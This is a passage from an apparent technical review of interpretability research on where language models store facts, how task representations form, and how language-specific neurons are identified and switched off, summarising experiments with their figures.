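A claim that a model stores a fact at layer 17 can therefore mean at least three things. The weakest is that a probe can decode the fact from the activations there. The second is that interfering with those activations changes the answer, which knowledge neurons and causal tracing test. The third is that changing the weights there changes the answer, which ROME tests. Hase and colleagues showed that the effect of interfering with a layer's activations does not reliably predict the effect of changing its weights.

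None of these establishes that only the weights at layer 17 hold the fact, or that deleting them would remove it. The location may also depend on the wording of the question, which the next section covers. The most useful meaning of "stored" for the separable world-model hypothesis would be stricter, with one set of weights supplying the fact to every prompt that needs it, in every language. The experiments so far in this section used only English, so they can't establish this. They do suggest that a successful edit is poor evidence of where the fact is stored.

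### Other model families

*Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated causal tracing on 17 models. The main comparison covers GPT-2 XL, LLaMA-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-1.5B and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model retrained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, using 100 facts that each model answered correctly. In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA, restoring the early MLPs had the largest effects, in line with the earlier work. In the two Qwen-based models, restoring early attention layers had unusually large effects, concentrated in the fourth layer.

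In the severing test, by contrast, severing the early attention layers in the Qwen-based models hardly reduced the effect. Choe and colleagues decided that severing had not suppressed attention properly, so they tried a third test. Five layers at a time, they set the output of attention or the MLP to zero at the subject's last token, then counted how many of the model's top 50 words at that token were related to the subject, according to Wikipedia. Early attention again mattered more than the MLPs.

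This is reasonable evidence that the model families differ, but weaker evidence that Qwen's attention weights store facts. Attention at the last token of "Space Needle" has to bring in the word "Space", so restoring its output may only restore which needle the sentence is about. The two Qwen-based models also share an ancestor, so they are closer to one independent case than two. Even so, researchers who plan to freeze or retrain "the knowledge layers" of a Qwen model can't safely assume that maps of where GPT-2 stores facts apply.

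### Building MLPs that store facts

Another approach is to write the weights of a fact-storing MLP by hand, which shows what an MLP can do without having to interpret a trained one. Any such memory has a minimum size. Specifying one capital out of 200 takes log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits, so storing the capitals of 200 countries takes about 1,530 bits however the weights are arranged. If each parameter holds a fixed number of bits, the number of parameters needed to store F facts with F possible answers grows at least in proportion to F log F.

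Storing one fact per neuron, as in the toy example, falls far short of this. If the stream has 4,096 numbers, each neuron has a key and a value of that length, so it would use 8,192 parameters to store 7.6 bits. Yet several studies have found that the number of facts a trained model stores grows with its size at the best possible rate, so trained models must be spreading facts over many neurons.

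*Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) presents an MLP that maps each key to a compressed code, then expands the code into the answer. It needed 5 to 150 times fewer parameters than the best earlier construction. For some kinds of embedding, its parameter count was within a constant factor of the theoretical minimum.

Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, gave a simpler account. A Hebbian memory stores facts by adding together one matrix for each, the product of the fact's value and its key. Suppose the keys for France and Italy have length 1 and overlap by 0.1. A query for France then returns Paris plus 0.1 of Rome. With thousands of facts, these small errors add up and can drown out the right answer. In Garcia and colleagues' construction, the neurons approximately square the overlaps, so 0.1 becomes 0.01. For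 F facts, m neurons and a stream of width d, with evenly spread keys and values, they proved that the gap between the right answer and its closest rival is at least

1 − C√(F log F / (m d))

where C is a constant. The number of parameters, W, is roughly proportional to m × d, so the MLP can hold a number of facts proportional to W / log W, which is the best possible rate. They also proved that any MLP is equivalent to a Hebbian memory of its own inputs and outputs, after a correction for neurons that tend to be active together.

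The gap must be well above zero for the memory to work inside a transformer, because attention delivers a slightly noisy key. Dugan and colleagues found that an MLP storing more facts was harder for the rest of the network to use.

Both teams then swapped one fact-storing MLP for another inside a small transformer. Dugan and colleagues' one-layer model produced the new facts correctly, and its loss on other tokens rose by only about 3%. When Garcia and colleagues changed 10% of the facts, swapping scored close to 100% on a measure that combines correct edits with a lack of side effects, while the worst of the earlier methods scored about 30%. So a transformer can keep its facts in a replaceable part and use them through a fixed interface. These experiments don't show whether ordinary training produces a similar separation in a large model, where facts are spread across dozens of layers.

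### Putting facts in a chosen place

Some researchers have tried to separate factual knowledge from language during training, instead of looking for a separation afterwards. In *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026) kept facts in an external database. They used another model to mark facts in about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia text and insert a database lookup before each one. In the sentence "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769", for example, a lookup for Napoleon's birth date and its result were inserted before the date. They left the result out of the training loss, so the model was not trained to memorise it, and the model could then copy the date from the result into the sentence.

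The model with 382 million parameters scored 31.9% on a test of factual accuracy in biographies. An ordinary model of the same size scored 14.0%, and LLaMA2-7B, which is about 18 times larger, scored 34.0%. On general language tasks, the 382-million-parameter model and the ordinary model had similar scores. In a test with fictional authors, deleting entries from the database removed the chosen facts without reducing the model's other abilities.

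The separation was incomplete. On a test of short factual completions, the model scored 58.1% with the database and 38.5% without it, while the ordinary model scored 52.0%. The model may have guessed some of the 38.5% without specific knowledge, but Zhao and colleagues accept that some facts remain in the weights. Their database holds only simple facts about named things, such as birth dates. Knowledge that does not fit into a table, such as how a negotiation usually goes, stays in the network with the grammar.

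Niimi (2026), in *The Mouth Is Not the Brain*, separated knowledge from language more completely, but on a much smaller problem. The "brain" is a network of about 31,000 parameters trained on the brands, prices, ratings and other features from 53,000 smartphone reviews. It assigns lower energy to more typical combinations of features. Moving an Apple phone from the middle price tier to the lowest raised the energy by 7.4%, while the same change for minor brands lowered it by 1.0%, which fits the real market. The "mouth" is GPT-2 with its weights frozen. A small adapter converts the brain's state into 16 vectors that GPT-2 processes as if they were words.

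Changing the rating from five stars to one lowered the average sentiment of the generated reviews from 0.845 to about zero, on a scale from −1 to 1. Changing the price or the brand had almost no effect on sentiment. The whole system predicted real reviews better than GPT-2 with only a written prompt (a loss of 3.32 against 3.59), but an adapter without the world model reached 3.52. The written prompt included the product's name, price and average rating, so the world model was not the only source of content. The design shows that a frozen language model can express the state of a separate module, but it provides little evidence about facts that GPT-2 learned from text.

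The closest experiment to separating language from task knowledge used selective gradient masking, which Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed in *Beyond Data Filtering* to remove dangerous knowledge from models. Before training, they reserve a small part of each layer for a target subject. Text labeled as being about that subject runs through the whole network but updates only the reserved weights. For some of the other text, they switch the reserved weights off, so the rest of the network learns to work without them. The remaining text trains the model normally. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

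Researchers tried to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on English Wikipedia. At the same loss on general topics, the resulting model was worse at predicting biology articles than models trained without those articles. This is possible because articles on other subjects also contain some biology, and the training tended to steer it into the weights reserved for biology. Retraining the model to the level of an ordinary model took 92 million tokens of biology text, compared with 13 million for a model that had "unlearned" biology after training. The method needed about 5% to 6% more computation to reach the same general performance.

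In another experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million parameters on simple children's stories in English and Spanish, reserving one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 MLP neurons in each layer for Spanish. After they deleted these, the model's Spanish was almost as poor as that of a model that had seen no Spanish, even though 1% of the Spanish text had been unlabelled. Its English was slightly worse, about as good as that of a model trained on filtered data for 80% of the run. When they left 20% of the Spanish text (about 144 million tokens) unlabelled, the remaining weights learned only as much Spanish as an ordinary model would from 965,000 tokens. Less Spanish leaked into the remaining weights of larger models, although the largest model was still tiny by current standards. All these results are losses on text, so they do not show which questions the models could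 still answer.

So training can confine most of a language to a small, removable set of weights. The result still falls short of the separable world model described earlier, because training on labelled Spanish text used the shared layers but, apart from the embeddings, could not change them. In terms of the second premise, the Spanish components could read from the common store but not write to it. Anything the model learned only from labelled Spanish text would therefore be in the reserved weights and be lost when those weights were removed. The experiment could not detect such losses because the Spanish stories were translations of the English ones.

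For facts from both languages to be stored in the same weights, training would have to store a Spanish sentence's grammar in one set of weights and its content in another. Labels on whole documents can't separate the two. Zhao and colleagues come closer by marking the fact inside each sentence, but they tested their models only in English.

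## Task representations and whether a fact depends on the question asked

To answer a question, a model must retrieve the right fact and determine what to do with it, such as name a capital, check a statement or translate a word. The internal state that encodes this operation is called a task representation. If models keep task representations separate from facts, the same stored fact could be used for every kind of question. Otherwise, the fact that Paris is the capital of France may be stored in different weights depending on how someone asks for it.

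### Task vectors and function vectors

Researchers usually study task representations through in-context learning, in which a model picks up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a model answers "Yellow", although nothing in the prompt names the task.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed that the early layers compress the examples into a single vector at the last arrow, and that the later layers apply this vector to the query. They tested the idea in three steps:

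1. They ran the model on the examples followed by a dummy query, such as "Plum →", and saved the residual stream at the last arrow after a middle layer. The dummy query kept information about the real query out of the saved vector.
2. They ran the model again on "Corn →" alone, with no examples.
3. During this second run, they overwrote the stream at the arrow with the saved vector, at the same layer, and let the run continue.

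With the vector, the models kept 80% to 90% of the accuracy they reached with examples in the prompt, across 18 tasks and seven models. Without it, they reached only 10% to 20%. In one of the tasks, naming a country's capital, the vector only has to carry the operation, and the later layers must retrieve the right city for each new country from the model's weights.

Hendel and colleagues also inserted the vector for one task into a prompt whose examples showed another. When the examples showed the last item of a list being returned and the vector came from the task of returning the first, the model gave the first item 78% of the time. The later layers evidently rely more on the vector than on the examples.

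Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced the same kind of information to particular attention heads. They averaged each head's output over many prompts for one task. They then ran prompts with shuffled answers, which demonstrate no task, and replaced one head's output at a time with its average to see how much the probability of the correct answer rose. In GPT-J, they kept the 10 most effective of the model's 448 heads. A task's function vector is the sum of those heads' average outputs for that task.

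Adding this vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through GPT-J raised its accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%, with no examples in the prompt. In Llama 2 70B, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. These figures cover only queries that the models could answer when given ten examples. The vector did little when Todd and colleagues added it in the late layers, so it probably triggers a computation in later layers instead of supplying the answer itself. It also worked in ordinary sentences, where the antonym vector made GPT-J complete 'The word "x", means' with an antonym 55.2% of the time, up from 1.5%.

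### When the task representation forms

Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, studied Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. They found a more complicated pattern than the one these results could suggest, in which a model settles on a task as it reads the examples and then holds on to it. Their prompts marked each question with "Q:" and each answer with "A:", and they tried to extract a task vector from each of these formatting tokens.

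For most tasks, only vectors from the colon just before an answer made the model perform the task in a new prompt. Vectors from the other formatting tokens had almost no effect, yet a probe could identify which of 14 tasks the prompt contained from nearly any formatting token. The task was therefore decodable throughout the prompt, but it was in a form that could affect the output only when an answer was due.

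When the answer required several different operations in a row, the vector usually supported only the first. On two counting tasks, such as counting the fruits in a list of three words, it recovered less than half of the accuracy the models reached with 32 examples. The method moves one vector at one layer, so it can't capture a task representation spread over several tokens or layers.

Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, conjectured that a task vector is a weighted combination of the examples in the prompt. If so, it might hold little more than a single blended example could. Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, therefore tried to capture what examples do to every attention head. They showed that a head's output with the examples present, u, is always

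u = w u′ + b

where u′ is the output with the examples hidden, w is the share of the head's attention that stays on the rest of the prompt, and b is what the head reads from the examples. If the head gives 60% of its attention to the examples, w is 0.4. Most earlier methods only add a fixed vector, which resembles b, and leave out the scaling by w.

Xiong and colleagues averaged w and b over several prompts and applied them to prompts without examples. This worked better overall than task vectors or function vectors across eight tasks, including mathematical reasoning. Only a few combinations of layer and position mattered much, and these differed between tasks, so the models do not seem to have one fixed location for the task.

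### Task representations that carry format and language

A function vector can depend on the prompt's format as well as on the operation. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted function vectors for seven relations, such as antonyms, from open-ended English prompts, open-ended French or Spanish prompts, and multiple-choice English prompts. For the same relation, the vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts were nearly orthogonal.

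They then looked for heads whose outputs were most alike for the same relation, whatever the format, and summed those heads' outputs into a "concept vector". In all four models they tested, none of the top five heads for concept vectors were among the top five for function vectors.

To compare the two, Opiełka and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B prompts that mixed antonyms with English-to-French translation. When one prompt ended with "salty", the model favoured the French translation and gave the antonym "sweet" a probability of only 2%. The table shows which tokens gained the most probability, in percentage points, when the researchers added an antonym vector.

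| Prompts that supplied the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English, open-ended | "sweet" (+56) | "sweet" (+49) |
| French, open-ended | "su" (+31) and "dou" (+27), which begin French words for "sweet" | "sweet" (+54) |
| English, multiple-choice | an opening bracket (+53) | "sweet" (+35) |

The function vector from French prompts carried both "give the opposite" and "answer in French". The model also has a more abstract representation of the relation, but the one that affects its answers most includes the language. Concept vectors usually had smaller effects, and almost none in prompts without examples. In the smaller models, function vectors from French prompts hardly raised the probability of French words. The type of question may matter more than the language. *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models* (2025) reports that function vectors from open-ended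 prompts grouped by relation in two languages, while those from multiple-choice prompts clustered together even when the relations differed.

Written instructions also seem to act mainly when the model produces its answer. In *Instructions shape Production of Language, not Processing*, Waldis, Choshen and colleagues (2026) had models judge sentences with "yes" or "no", for example on whether they were grammatical or plausible. The instruction came before the sentence, came after it, or was replaced by four labelled examples. The researchers trained probes to predict the correct judgement from the sentence tokens and from the answer tokens.

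Across the three prompts, probe accuracy varied by at most 0.7 points either way on the sentence's tokens and by 2.2 points at the answer. When the sentence came first, the attention mask prevented its tokens from reflecting the instruction, yet the probes there did about as well. The model therefore computes much of the judgement without being told which judgement to make.

Waldis and colleagues then blocked attention to the instruction. Blocking it only for the sentence's tokens lowered the model's accuracy by 4 points, while blocking it for all later tokens lowered accuracy by 58. Part of the 58-point drop must come from the model losing access to the instruction to reply "yes" or "no", which the scoring required. The 4-point drop is more informative. It fits a model that represents France in much the same way whatever the question, and uses the task representation later to determine its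 answer. The experiment covered only yes-or-no judgements.

### One fact in several question formats

Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, tested directly whether each fact has one store. They used facts of five types: capitals, official languages, the countries of landmarks, the cities of company headquarters and the instruments that musicians play. They put each fact to the models in several formats:

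| Format | Example |
|---|---|
| Completion | The capital city of France is |
| Fill in the blank | The capital city of France is ___. |
| Open question | What is the capital city of France? |
| Multiple choice | The same question with four cities to choose from |
| Negative multiple choice | Which of two cities is not the capital of France? |
| Verification | True or false: the capital city of France is Paris. |
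| Two-step question | What is the capital of the country that contains a given landmark? |

In their first experiment, they tracked OLMo 3 7B across 105 checkpoints, saved versions of the model from different stages of training. If the model uses the same store of facts for every format, a fact it can recall in one format should be available in every other format it has mastered. They counted a fact as known in a format when the probability of the right answer, corrected for guessing, averaged above 0.6 over ten wordings. They counted a format as mastered once the model knew a quarter of the facts in it.

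The model mastered open questions at about step 85,000 and multiple-choice questions at about step 99,000. So if it could answer the open question about France at step 85,000, it should have been able to answer the multiple-choice version by step 99,000. Such predictions failed for 47.9% of 1,031 fact-format combinations, and for 50.3% in a 32-billion-parameter model.

However, a quarter of the facts is a low threshold. A model that has only just reached it may still be learning to use the format, so some of these failures might come from that incomplete learning rather than from the facts being stored separately.

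The second experiment looked for the parts of the network behind each combination of fact and format, in OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 models. For each combination, Elhelo and colleagues trained an on/off switch for every attention head and MLP neuron. The training favoured a set of parts that met four conditions:

- Necessity: switching the set off reduces the model to guessing on that fact in that format.
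- Sufficiency: if the prompt contains "xx" in place of "France", patching in the set's activations from a normal run restores the answer.
- Specificity: neither intervention affects the same fact in other formats, or other facts in the same format.
- Sparsity: the set is as small as possible.

They also barred each search from using parts that an earlier search for the same fact had chosen, and tested the sets on wordings that the searches had not used. For official languages in OLMo 2 7B, switching off a set reduced accuracy on its own combination by 29% to 89%, depending on the format, and changed accuracy elsewhere by no more than 8%. Patching recovered 69% to 102% of the accuracy lost when the country's name was missing.

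When Elhelo and colleagues let the searches reuse parts, the sets for different formats still had little in common. On average, two sets shared 5% of their combined neurons, compared with 0.4% for random sets from the same layers.

Elhelo and colleagues point out that if the formats shared a single store and differed only in how they read from it, damage to a format's reader should harm every fact in that format, and damage to the store should harm the fact in every format. The damage they observed followed neither pattern.

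This rules out damage to a simple reader or a simple store, but it doesn't rule out a shared store that the searches missed. The searches penalised any part that affected other combinations, so they would tend to avoid a shared store even if one existed. The results show that models have format-specific parts for individual facts, but not how much they rely on shared ones. In other experiments, covered later, swapping one internal concept changed the answers to several questions, which is hard to explain if every question has a completely separate store.

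The separation may also depend less on format than it appears to. If a model holds several interchangeable copies of a fact, two searches for that fact in the same format might also find separate sets. Elhelo and colleagues suggest checking this in future work.

### Why multiple choice is more entangled

Some formats were easier to isolate than others. Elhelo and colleagues measured this with an entanglement score, which averages three numbers: the share of accuracy left on the target, the change in accuracy on other facts in the same format, and the change in accuracy on the same fact in other formats. A score of zero means perfect separation. If switching off a set cuts accuracy on the target by 80%, and changes it by 5% on other facts and 10% in other formats, the score is (0.20 + 0.05 + 0.10) / 3, or about 0.12.

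The average was 0.11 for formats in which the model produces the answer and 0.21 for those in which it judges or selects one. True-or-false statements (0.25) and negative multiple choice (0.24) account for most of the gap. Ordinary multiple choice scored 0.15, slightly above open questions at 0.12.

The likely reason is that recognising an answer takes less knowledge than producing it. A multiple-choice prompt about France already contains the word "Paris", so a weak association from any of several places in the network may be enough for the model to select it. To stop the model from choosing "Paris", a search would then have to remove more of these associations, including some that other formats use.

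The training history of OLMo 3 fits this explanation. When the model first knew a fact in a recognition format, the fact appeared on time in formats other than verification in 3% to 42% of cases. When it first knew a fact in a production format, the range was 40% to 90%.

### What written reasoning adds

Models often recall more facts when they reason in writing before they answer, a technique called chain-of-thought. Elhelo and colleagues hypothesised that the reasoning draws on parts of the network used for other question formats. For example, a model turns a multiple-choice question into a completion when it writes "The Kharga Oasis is in Egypt" before picking an option.

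In Gemma 2 9B, on questions about landmarks, switching off the set for the format in use cut the accuracy of direct answers by 20% to 72%, depending on the format, but cut the accuracy of answers with written reasoning by only 12% to 30%. Switching off the most damaging set for any other format cut accuracy by at most 8% for direct answers and by 11% to 31% for answers with reasoning.

Both results fit the hypothesis, but the first is stronger evidence. The second could have a simpler cause, because a reasoning passage may run to 200 tokens, which gives any kind of damage more chances to derail it. Damaging the same number of randomly chosen components would show how much of the loss comes from this general effect.

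### Learning facts from statements and questions together

Training may determine whether a fact is tied to one format. In *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) invented 10,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography of each, giving their birth date, birth city, university, job, employer and blood type, in that order. They fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on all the biographies and on questions and answers about 5,000 of the people, then tested it with questions about the other 5,000, who had appeared only in biographies.

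A version of the model trained on the biographies first and the questions afterwards answered 35.9% of the new questions correctly. A version trained on both together, in random order, answered 74.7%. An earlier experiment by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li had found a larger gap, 9.7% against 88.6%. The two-stage model still recalled 97.2% of the facts when it completed the biographies, so forgetting does not explain the difference.

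The two-stage model did much better on facts from early in the biography. It correctly answered 78.9% of questions about birth dates, which came first, but only 19.1% of those about jobs, which came fourth. To find out why, Zhang and colleagues trained a probe to predict the first token of a person's job from the model's state at the end of a question. They applied the same probe to the model's state just before the job in the biography.

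The probe's accuracy differed greatly between the two states in the two-stage model, but much less in the mixed model. When Zhang and colleagues shortened the biography to the sentence about the job, the difference fell below 10 points in both models.

So the problem was mostly the length of the text before the fact, not the switch from statement to question. In a biography, the model's hidden state just before the job also reflects the person's birth date, birth city and university. In terms of key-value memories, the two-stage model probably stored the job under a key that the short question does not reproduce. Mixed training favors a key that works for both the biography and the question.

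This suggests that format-specific storage is partly a product of the training schedule. The schedule can't be the whole explanation, because ordinary web text mixes statements with questions, and Elhelo and colleagues still found format-specific parts in models trained on it.

### Adding new cities to a learned map

Even if a model has a shared representation, new training may not use it. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, tested this in a simple, fully controlled world made up of the coordinates of 5,075 real cities, each named with a random number. A small six-layer transformer never saw the coordinates. It learned from problems such as dist(c_0865,c_4879)=769, which gives the distance between two cities. The seven tasks were distance, angle, triangle area, perimeter, compass direction, whether a city lies inside a shape, and whether two line segments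 cross.

A linear probe could usually read the coordinates from the representations of networks trained on a single task, but these networks arranged the cities differently from one another. Park compared the arrangements with centered kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity score from 0 to 1 that ignores rotation and overall scale. When networks trained on two or three tasks each, the average similarity rose to about 0.85 in the later layers, even between networks with no tasks in common. In a network trained on all seven tasks, the main directions of variation among the cities formed a recognisable map of the world.

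Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic, called them Atlantis, and fine-tuned the seven-task network on problems that included them. In each run, the Atlantis problems came from only one task. After training on angles, the network could use the new cities in all the other tasks to a significant degree, but after training on distances, it could use them only for distances.

Next, Park fine-tuned networks on two tasks at once. Pairs that included distance did worse than fine-tuning on the better of the two tasks alone, even though both sets of problems were correct and consistent with the same map. Networks fine-tuned only on distance also had the representations least similar to those of the other single-task networks. Park calls such tasks "divergent".

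A probe trained to read coordinates from ordinary cities located the Atlantis cities well after fine-tuning on tasks that did not include distance. When the fine-tuning included distance, the probe's errors were nearly ten times larger. A network trained on the Atlantis cities from the start represented them as accurately as any others, so their location did not cause the errors.

Park's explanation is that a network can use a shared map to compute its answers while the updates from training bypass that map. This resembles the earlier thought experiment about Zorvia, in which training in English could change the English writer and leave the shared store unchanged. Alternatively, the network may never have relied on the shared map for distances, even though a probe could read the coordinates.

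The network was tiny, and only one of its seven tasks was clearly divergent, so it is unclear how common the problem is in large language models.

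## Language-specific neurons and what happens when they are switched off

Under the separable world-model hypothesis, a model has a shared store of facts and components that handle particular languages. The hypothesis's third premise is that researchers can change those components without altering the store. Most of the search for them has focused on MLP neurons, because a researcher can record a neuron's activity on text in many languages, switch it off and see which languages the model gets worse at.

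### Finding neurons by how often they fire

The best-known method is language activation probability entropy (LAPE), which Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, applied to models such as LLaMA-2 and BLOOM. They ran each model on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language, in up to seven languages. For each neuron and language, they recorded the share of tokens on which the neuron's activation was above zero. They divided these shares by their sum, so that they added up to one, and calculated the entropy:

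LAPE = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

where pₖ is the adjusted share for language k. Entropy is low when one language accounts for most of the firing and highest when every language accounts for an equal part. Tang and colleagues kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy, provided that they also fired often enough in at least one language. In LLaMA-2 70B, "often enough" meant on more than 51.5% of tokens.

Here is the calculation for three invented neurons and three languages, where the highest possible entropy is ln 3, or 1.099:

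| Neuron | Fires on English | Fires on Chinese | Fires on French | Adjusted shares | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6% | 60% | 6% | 0.083, 0.833, 0.083 | 0.566 |
| B | 50% | 55% | 45% | 0.333, 0.367, 0.300 | 1.095 |
| C | 0.1% | 2% | 0.1% | 0.045, 0.909, 0.045 | 0.368 |

LAPE would label neuron A as specific to Chinese and ignore neuron B. Neuron C has the lowest entropy, but it fires too rarely to pass the threshold.

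However, LAPE measures how often a neuron fires and ignores what it adds to the output, so the model may not need neuron A for Chinese. Suppose the model completes 法国的首都是 ("The capital of France is") with 巴黎 ("Paris") at a probability of 0.60, and that neuron A adds 0.02 to the logit for 巴黎 while neuron B adds 2. Switching off A leaves the probability at about 0.60, but switching off B cuts it to 0.17. The model needs B to answer in Chinese, but LAPE discards B because it fires just as often in English and French.

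In LLaMA-2 70B, LAPE selected about 23,000 of 2.29 million neurons. Each language other than English had between about 5,000 and 6,200, while English had only 836. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) reports that English also had the fewest in each model it covers, probably because English dominates the training text and the model learns English with neurons that also serve other languages. Most of the neurons LAPE selected were near the two ends of the network. The second layer had about 7,000, layers 5 to 47 had about 100 each, and the last four layers had more than 1,000 each.

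Tang and colleagues then set each language's neurons to zero and had GPT-4 grade the model's answers to open questions from 1 to 10. Switching off the Chinese neurons lowered the average grade for Chinese answers from 4.30 to 2.46, while switching off random neurons lowered it only to 4.18. Grades for related languages also fell. For example, switching off the French neurons lowered the grade for Spanish from 3.51 to 2.29, almost as much as switching off the Spanish neurons, which lowered it to 2.01.

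Asked in simplified Chinese to describe reaching the summit of Everest, the damaged model wrote in traditional characters mixed with English sentences. But it still described a climber who felt excited at the summit, much as the intact model did. This one answer suggests that the damaged model had lost control of the language but kept the content.

### Steering the language of the answer

Researchers can also turn these neurons up. LLaMA-2 often replies in English to questions in other languages, so Tang and colleagues raised the activation of the requested language's neurons to their average on text in that language. Language fidelity, the share of answers in the requested language, rose from 0.40 to 0.99 for Indonesian, from 0.60 to 0.97 for Vietnamese and from 0.87 to 0.99 for Chinese. GPT-4's grades for content rose slightly in five of the six languages and fell slightly in Vietnamese.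 When the team switched off the Spanish neurons and turned up the Chinese ones, the model answered a Spanish question about time management in fluent Chinese, apart from the English word "Time" at the start.

This intervention changes the language and mostly preserves the content, as the hypothesis predicts. But the questions were open-ended, and a grade for general quality wouldn't show whether particular facts had changed.

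### Finding neurons by what they contribute

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?*, measured the effect of each neuron directly. A neuron's importance for a document is how far the layer's output moves when the neuron is set to zero:

importance = ‖layer output without the neuron − layer output with it‖

A neuron counts as specific to Chinese if its importance is above a threshold for every document in a Chinese collection. Testing neurons one at a time would be slow, so the method, called parallel language-specific neuron detection (PLND), calculates the effects of all neurons in a layer at once. PLND also covers attention because Zhao and colleagues define a neuron as any row or column of a weight matrix.

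The tests used two models with 7 billion parameters each, Vicuna and Mistral. Switching off the language-specific neurons, about 0.13% of the total, reduced Vicuna's average score for summarising texts in French, Chinese, Spanish and Russian from 26.6 to 0.37. The score measures overlap with a reference summary. Switching off the same number of random neurons left the score at 26.7.

The rule has a weakness, because a neuron that matters for every Chinese document may matter for every English document too. Switching off the selected neurons in Vicuna's early layers lowered accuracy on a reading test by 7.9 points in other languages and 0.5 points in English, while switching them off in the middle layers lowered it by 15.3 points in other languages and 15.9 in English. On questions about common knowledge, switching off only the middle layers' attention neurons lowered accuracy by 24.1 points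 in English and 9.2 in other languages. Many of these "language-specific" neurons therefore probably serve every language. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the middle layers solve problems in English, an idea the next section examines. They chose the boundaries between early, middle and late layers using the same reading test in Chinese, which makes the contrast on that test a little less independent.

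Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, use layer-wise relevance propagation to trace the model's output back to individual neurons. The method divides the output score among the components of the last layer according to their contributions, then divides each component's share among the components below it, keeping the total the same at every layer. This gives each neuron a relevance value for each text. For every language, they calculate the kurtosis of each neuron's values, which is high when the neuron has a large effect on a few texts and almost none on the rest. They select neurons with high kurtosis in one language and low kurtosis in the others. This choice seems questionable, because a neuron that contributes steadily to every Chinese sentence could have low kurtosis and be missed.

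The table shows how many points of accuracy LLaMA-2 7B lost on multiple-choice tests when Le and Li switched off the neurons they had found.

| Neurons switched off | English test | Chinese test | Vietnamese test |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 11.0 | 6.7 | 9.1 |
| Vietnamese | 10.6 | 6.5 | 14.9 |
| Chinese | 2.1 | 1.6 | 3.8 |

Only the Vietnamese neurons had a clear effect on their own language when switched off, and even then the English score fell by 10.6 points. Switching off the Chinese neurons lowered the Vietnamese score more than the Chinese score. Switching off the same number of random neurons lowered the Chinese score by 3.1 points, about twice as much as switching off the Chinese neurons did. Before any neurons were switched off, the model scored only 34.7% in Chinese and 37.2% in Vietnamese on four-option tests, where guessing gives 25%, so its scores had little room to fall.

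Le and Li ran the same tests with LAPE's neurons, and no score fell by more than 1.2 points. The grade for open-ended Chinese answers rose from 2.37 to 2.67. Tang and colleagues, by contrast, found large losses in the 70-billion-parameter model. The smaller model's poor Chinese may explain the difference, but the result is still a reason not to assume that LAPE's neurons are necessary in every model.

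### Comparing whole distributions

LAPE also discards information by recording only whether an activation is above zero. Many newer models replace the original σ with a smoother function that lets small negative values through. A neuron might average −0.2 on English text and −0.05 on everything else. It would almost never "fire", but its value would still distinguish English from other text.

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) therefore compares the full range of a neuron's activations in each pair of languages. The overlap between two languages is the area that their distributions share:

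overlap(k, k′) = ∫ min(pₖ(v), pₖ′(v)) dv

The overlap between two languages is 1 if the neuron behaves identically in both and 0 if its values never coincide. For each neuron, the method splits the languages into two groups so that the largest overlap between the groups is as small as possible. If that overlap is low enough, the method assigns the neuron to the smaller group, which may contain one language or several.

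The researchers tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with seven languages. They replaced each neuron's activation with its average over the other languages, rather than setting it to zero. With 2,972 single-language neurons, this raised the NLL by an average of 1.20 nats in the target language and 0.006 in the other languages. Moving the same number of randomly chosen neurons by the same number of standard deviations raised the target language's NLL by only 0.013 nats. The damage therefore depended on which neurons they changed, not just on how far they moved them.

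Chinese was an exception. Replacing the neurons associated only with Chinese raised its NLL by just 0.01 nats, because 93% of the neurons associated with Chinese were also associated with another language, usually Japanese. Replacing the 232 neurons associated with both Chinese and Japanese raised the NLL by 1.24 nats in Chinese and 0.92 in Japanese. The two languages share many characters, which probably explains the overlap.

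The team also measured performance on two tasks. Belebele has multiple-choice questions about short passages, and MGSM has school maths problems in several languages. The table shows the average drop in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Model and test | Target language | Other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Belebele | 4.94 | −0.02 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MGSM | 9.44 | 0.18 |
| SmolLM3-3B, Belebele | 5.56 | 0.15 |
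| SmolLM3-3B, MGSM | 7.76 | −0.40 |

Llama began at 47.0% on Belebele, 22 points above guessing, and lost about 5 points. Its next-token loss rose by 1.20 nats, so the typical probability it gave the correct next token fell to less than a third of its former value. The model became much worse at predicting text in the language but only somewhat worse at understanding it.

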